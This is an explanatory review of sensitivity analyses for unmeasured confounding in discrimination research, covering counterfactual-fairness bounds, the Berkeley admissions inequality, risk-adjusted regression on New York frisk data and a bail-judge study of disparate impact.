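Comparing a missing variable with a recorded benchmark is useful only if someone can argue that the missing variable is no stronger. Analysts choose benchmarks from the recorded variables, and an office may record age but not the strength of the evidence because age is easier to record. A recorded variable may also look stronger or weaker than it is. If savings are missing and tend to rise with income, the coefficient on income includes some of the influence of savings.

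Strezhnev found another problem with the usual calculation. It makes a result look more fragile than it is when everyone in a cluster has the same value of the treatment. A discrimination study has this structure if it compares neighbourhoods by racial composition but uses individual loan applications as its cases. A confounder of the treatment can then only work through differences between neighbourhoods, so it cannot explain why two neighbours receive different decisions. The usual calculation does not account for this limit.

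Strezhnev's example is a study of whether county-level exposure to rising seas affects individuals' support for climate policy. Only 32% of the remaining variation in support was between counties. Correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%, and the extreme-case threshold from 0.59% to 1.83%. Benchmarks are also wrong if the covariates they use vary within clusters, so Strezhnev adds each covariate's cluster average to the regression.

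In *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, Knaeble and Hughes (2025) limit hidden confounding without benchmarks by having the analyst state the largest share of variation in the outcome that all causes together, recorded or not, could explain. Suppose the recorded facts explain 30% of the variation in approvals, and experts believe that all causes together could explain at most 50%, because loan officers are inconsistent. Hidden factors can then explain at most (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 29%, of the remaining variation. To complete the calculation, the analyst also sets a limit for the treatment.

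Knaeble and Hughes say the method works best where there is some natural randomness. Sex meets this condition in a whole population, though not necessarily in selected records. Race meets it much less well, because ancestry largely determines a person's race.

### Kilbertus and colleagues on counterfactual fairness

Machine learning researchers later asked whether an algorithm that is fair according to a causal model would remain fair if the model had omitted a hidden cause. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, compared two models of the same data. Their first example predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores, with race as the sensitive attribute.

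1. Fit Model A, in which race affects grades and test scores, grades affect test scores, and the two error terms are independent. Train a predictor on the error terms alone, which makes it counterfactually fair if Model A is right.
2. Fit Model B, which has the same arrows but lets the errors have a correlation of p, as they would if motivation raised both grades and scores.
3. Use Model B to compute the grades and scores that each student would have had as a member of another race, and give them to the predictor.
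4. Average the squared change in its predictions. If Model A were right, the change would be zero.

With two variables, the worst case within a limit on p occurs at the limit. With three or more, finding it requires a search over possible correlations. Kilbertus and colleagues ran such a search for their second example, which used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation.

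In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then levelled off or climbed slowly, and rose again near the end. In the law school data, negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and unstable computation caused the last, so the exact shape of the curves may not be reliable. At every correlation, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not, but the scores measured different things. For the ordinary predictors, "unfairness" was the distance between their output and the fair predictor's on the real data, not the change in their own output when race changed.

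The method also assumes that the attribute itself is unconfounded, so the test is less demanding than it sounds. If the law school model were entirely linear, a hidden cause of grades and scores would distort the estimated effect of grades on scores, but an opposite error in the direct effect of race would cancel the distortion exactly, and the predictor would stay fair at any p. The curves therefore show the consequences of getting nonlinear relationships wrong. They don't address the objection that selection into law school links race to the error terms.

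### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) study the harder case, in which the hidden cause does affect the attribute. They allow it to also affect the outcome, the mediators or the confounders. They limit its strength with a version of the marginal sensitivity model that has separate Γ values for the mediators and the outcome.

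Existing sensitivity models handle only one intervention, while a direct effect combines one group's treatment with another group's mediators. Schröder and colleagues therefore break each effect into terms that the data determine and terms that involve only one intervention. They bound the second kind and recombine the terms to get sharp bounds on each effect. They then train a neural network to predict well while keeping the worst case for each effect close to zero.

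They compared this robust model with a standard one and with a "naive" one that is designed to be fair but assumes no hidden confounding. The bounds below are averages over five runs in one simulated setting, where a hidden variable affects both the attribute and the outcome.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
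| Naive | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Achieving this made the robust model less accurate. In the same setting, it ranked a positive case above a negative one 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the standard model and 79% for the naive one. At the next level of confounding, the robust model's figure fell to 52%, while the other two were both at 80%. At 52%, the robust model was barely better than random guessing, which is fair by this measure whatever the hidden causes are.

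The simulation's published equations draw the hidden variable from a normal distribution with a mean between 1 and 4, the "confounding level", and a variance of about 0.02. Raising the mean shifts everyone's value by the same amount. A variable confounds only to the extent that people differ on it, so the higher levels do not test much more confounding than the lower ones.

Schröder and colleagues tested their method on real data by using a survey of US prison inmates to predict sentences for drug offences. They treated prison history as the mediator, and family members' imprisonment and citizenship as the hidden confounders. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model, trained with Γ = 2, predicted similar sentences for both groups. The true effects are unknown, so the example shows that the method runs but can't show that its bounds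 are right. The survey also covers only people who went to prison, and Γ does not measure the effect of that selection.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Neither of those methods covers the hidden cause that William Kruskal worried about at Berkeley, one shared by department and admission. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, do. They assume that nothing confounds sex, and they put no limit on the strength of the hidden cause. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it can influence the decision only through the choice of department, which makes it what economists call an instrument. The records must then satisfy an inequality that Judea Pearl derived in 1995. For every department d,

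max P(d, admitted | sex) + max P(d, rejected | sex) ≤ 1,

where each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and women. If the records violate this, there is direct discrimination, whatever the hidden cause.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that the inequality is sharp here, so records that satisfy it are always compatible with no discrimination. But records can satisfy it easily. The left-hand side can't exceed the share of men who apply to the department plus the share of women who do. In the six-department Berkeley table, that sum is largest for department C, at 12% + 32% = 44%, so the inequality would hold even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. The hypothetical university with two departments also satisfies the inequality, at 80%, although its entire gap was direct discrimination. Answering Kruskal's objection at Berkeley therefore takes a judgment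 about how strong the hidden cause could plausibly be, as well as statistics.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* also sets no limit on the strength of hidden confounding. Its algorithm first finds the causal graphs that fit the data and removes those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, it draws many possible distributions of the hidden variables, computes the fairness measure for each draw, and reports the range that contains most of the results. For COMPAS, the estimated spurious effect on the risk score was positive when race changes to African-American, and the estimated direct effect was negative when age changes from young to old. In any Bayesian interval of this sort, the starting assumptions determine how often the algorithm draws each of two values that the data cannot distinguish, so the interval may be narrower than the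 data justify. Reporting the full range of the draws avoids this but gives a wider interval.

Some proposals for formal audits now include sensitivity analysis too. In one audit in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), a system is non-compliant if the lower end of the confidence interval for its causal effect exceeds 0.05. The lower end was still about 0.21 at the highest confounding strength tested, 1.5 on the audit's own scale, so the system remained non-compliant. Reporting results for the whole range of confounding strengths is better than reporting one estimate, but a regulator would still have to ask why the range ends at 1.5 and what real factor would be that strong.

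### Leaving out too much and putting in too much

Analysts who fear hidden confounding tend to adjust for every variable they have, to avoid leaving out something relevant to the decision (omitted-variable bias). Jongbin Jung and colleagues argue that this can produce the opposite error, included-variable bias, which comes from adjusting for something that doesn't justify the decision.

Suppose every applicant has a 10% risk of default, but the lender approves only 50% of applicants from one district and 80% from the rest of the city. If 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 live in that district, the approval rates are 74% for group 0 and 62% for group 1. Adjusting for district removes the whole 12-point gap, even though district is unrelated to default risk.

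Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which has three steps.

1. Use all the recorded variables to estimate each person's risk of the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about, such as default.
2. Regress the decision on group and estimated risk, with no other controls.
3. Work out how far the result could move if the estimated risks differed from the true ones by a given amount on average.

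In the example, district gets no weight in the estimate of risk, so the regression gives the full 12 points. A variable that does predict default affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts default. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York City, where the decision was whether to frisk someone and the risk was that the person had a weapon. They found that ordinary regressions can substantially understate the disparities.

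This estimates disparate impact, which can be large even when the causal effect of perceived race is zero. The lender in the example would treat two applicants from the same district alike. Whether adjusting for district is an error therefore depends on whether the complaint is that the lender reacts to race or that its rule hurts one group for no good reason.

The method also assumes ignorability. Police find out whether someone has a weapon mostly by frisking, so the analyst has to use the results for people officers frisked to estimate the risk for people they let go without a frisk. If officers noticed something that the records omit, those estimates will be wrong, which is why the method includes the third step.

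### Bail judges

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull found a way to learn about risk without recording everything the decision-maker saw. Their 2022 study examines bail in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. They ask whether judges release white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at the same rate, where "the same potential" means that the defendants would behave the same way if released.

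Let V = 1 for a defendant who would commit misconduct if released, V = 0 for one who would not, and Y = 1 for release. If μ is the share of group a with V = 1, the release rate among those who would not commit misconduct is

P(Y = 1 | V = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 1, V = 0 | A = a)/(1 − μ).

The numerator is the share of the group that judges released and that stayed out of trouble, which is in the records. Only μ is unknown, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. If cases are assigned to judges as if at random, all judges face the same mix of defendants, but some are far more lenient than others. For a judge who releases nearly everyone, the misconduct rate is close to μ. The researchers therefore estimate μ separately for each race by extrapolating the pattern across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

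An invented example shows the arithmetic.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80% | 71% |
| Released, no misconduct | 68% | 56% |
| Released, misconduct | 12% | 15% |
| μ, from the pattern across judges | 20% | 30% |
| Release rate if V = 0 | 85% | 80% |
| Release rate if V = 1 | 60% | 50% |

The raw gap is 9 points. Among defendants with equal potential, the gap is 5 points if V = 0 and 10 if V = 1, which averages to about 6 when the groups are equally large. The other 3 points reflect the difference in risk.

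Arnold, Dobbie and Hull concluded that about two thirds of New York's roughly 7-point gap in release rates was disparate impact of this kind, so the raw comparison overstated the disparate impact by about half. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race to guess at risk.

A regression on defendants' records could not have reached this answer with the same assurance, because a judge may respond to things the records omit, such as a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument. The study does not need to identify those things. It assumes that judges are randomly assigned to cases, which is easier to defend than assuming that race is randomly assigned, because courts often assign cases by rota. It also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, which could be false if they attach different conditions to release.

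The extrapolation to an imaginary judge who releases everyone affects the conclusion most. If μ for group 1 in the example were 35% instead of 30%, the 6-point disparity would fall to about 4 points. Such an error is less likely when some real judges release almost everyone.

Like risk-adjusted regression, the bail study measures disparate impact, so it does not estimate what would happen if a judge perceived the same defendant's race differently. It also begins after arrest and counts rearrest as misconduct, so it classifies any gap in release rates that stems from biased policing as a difference in risk.
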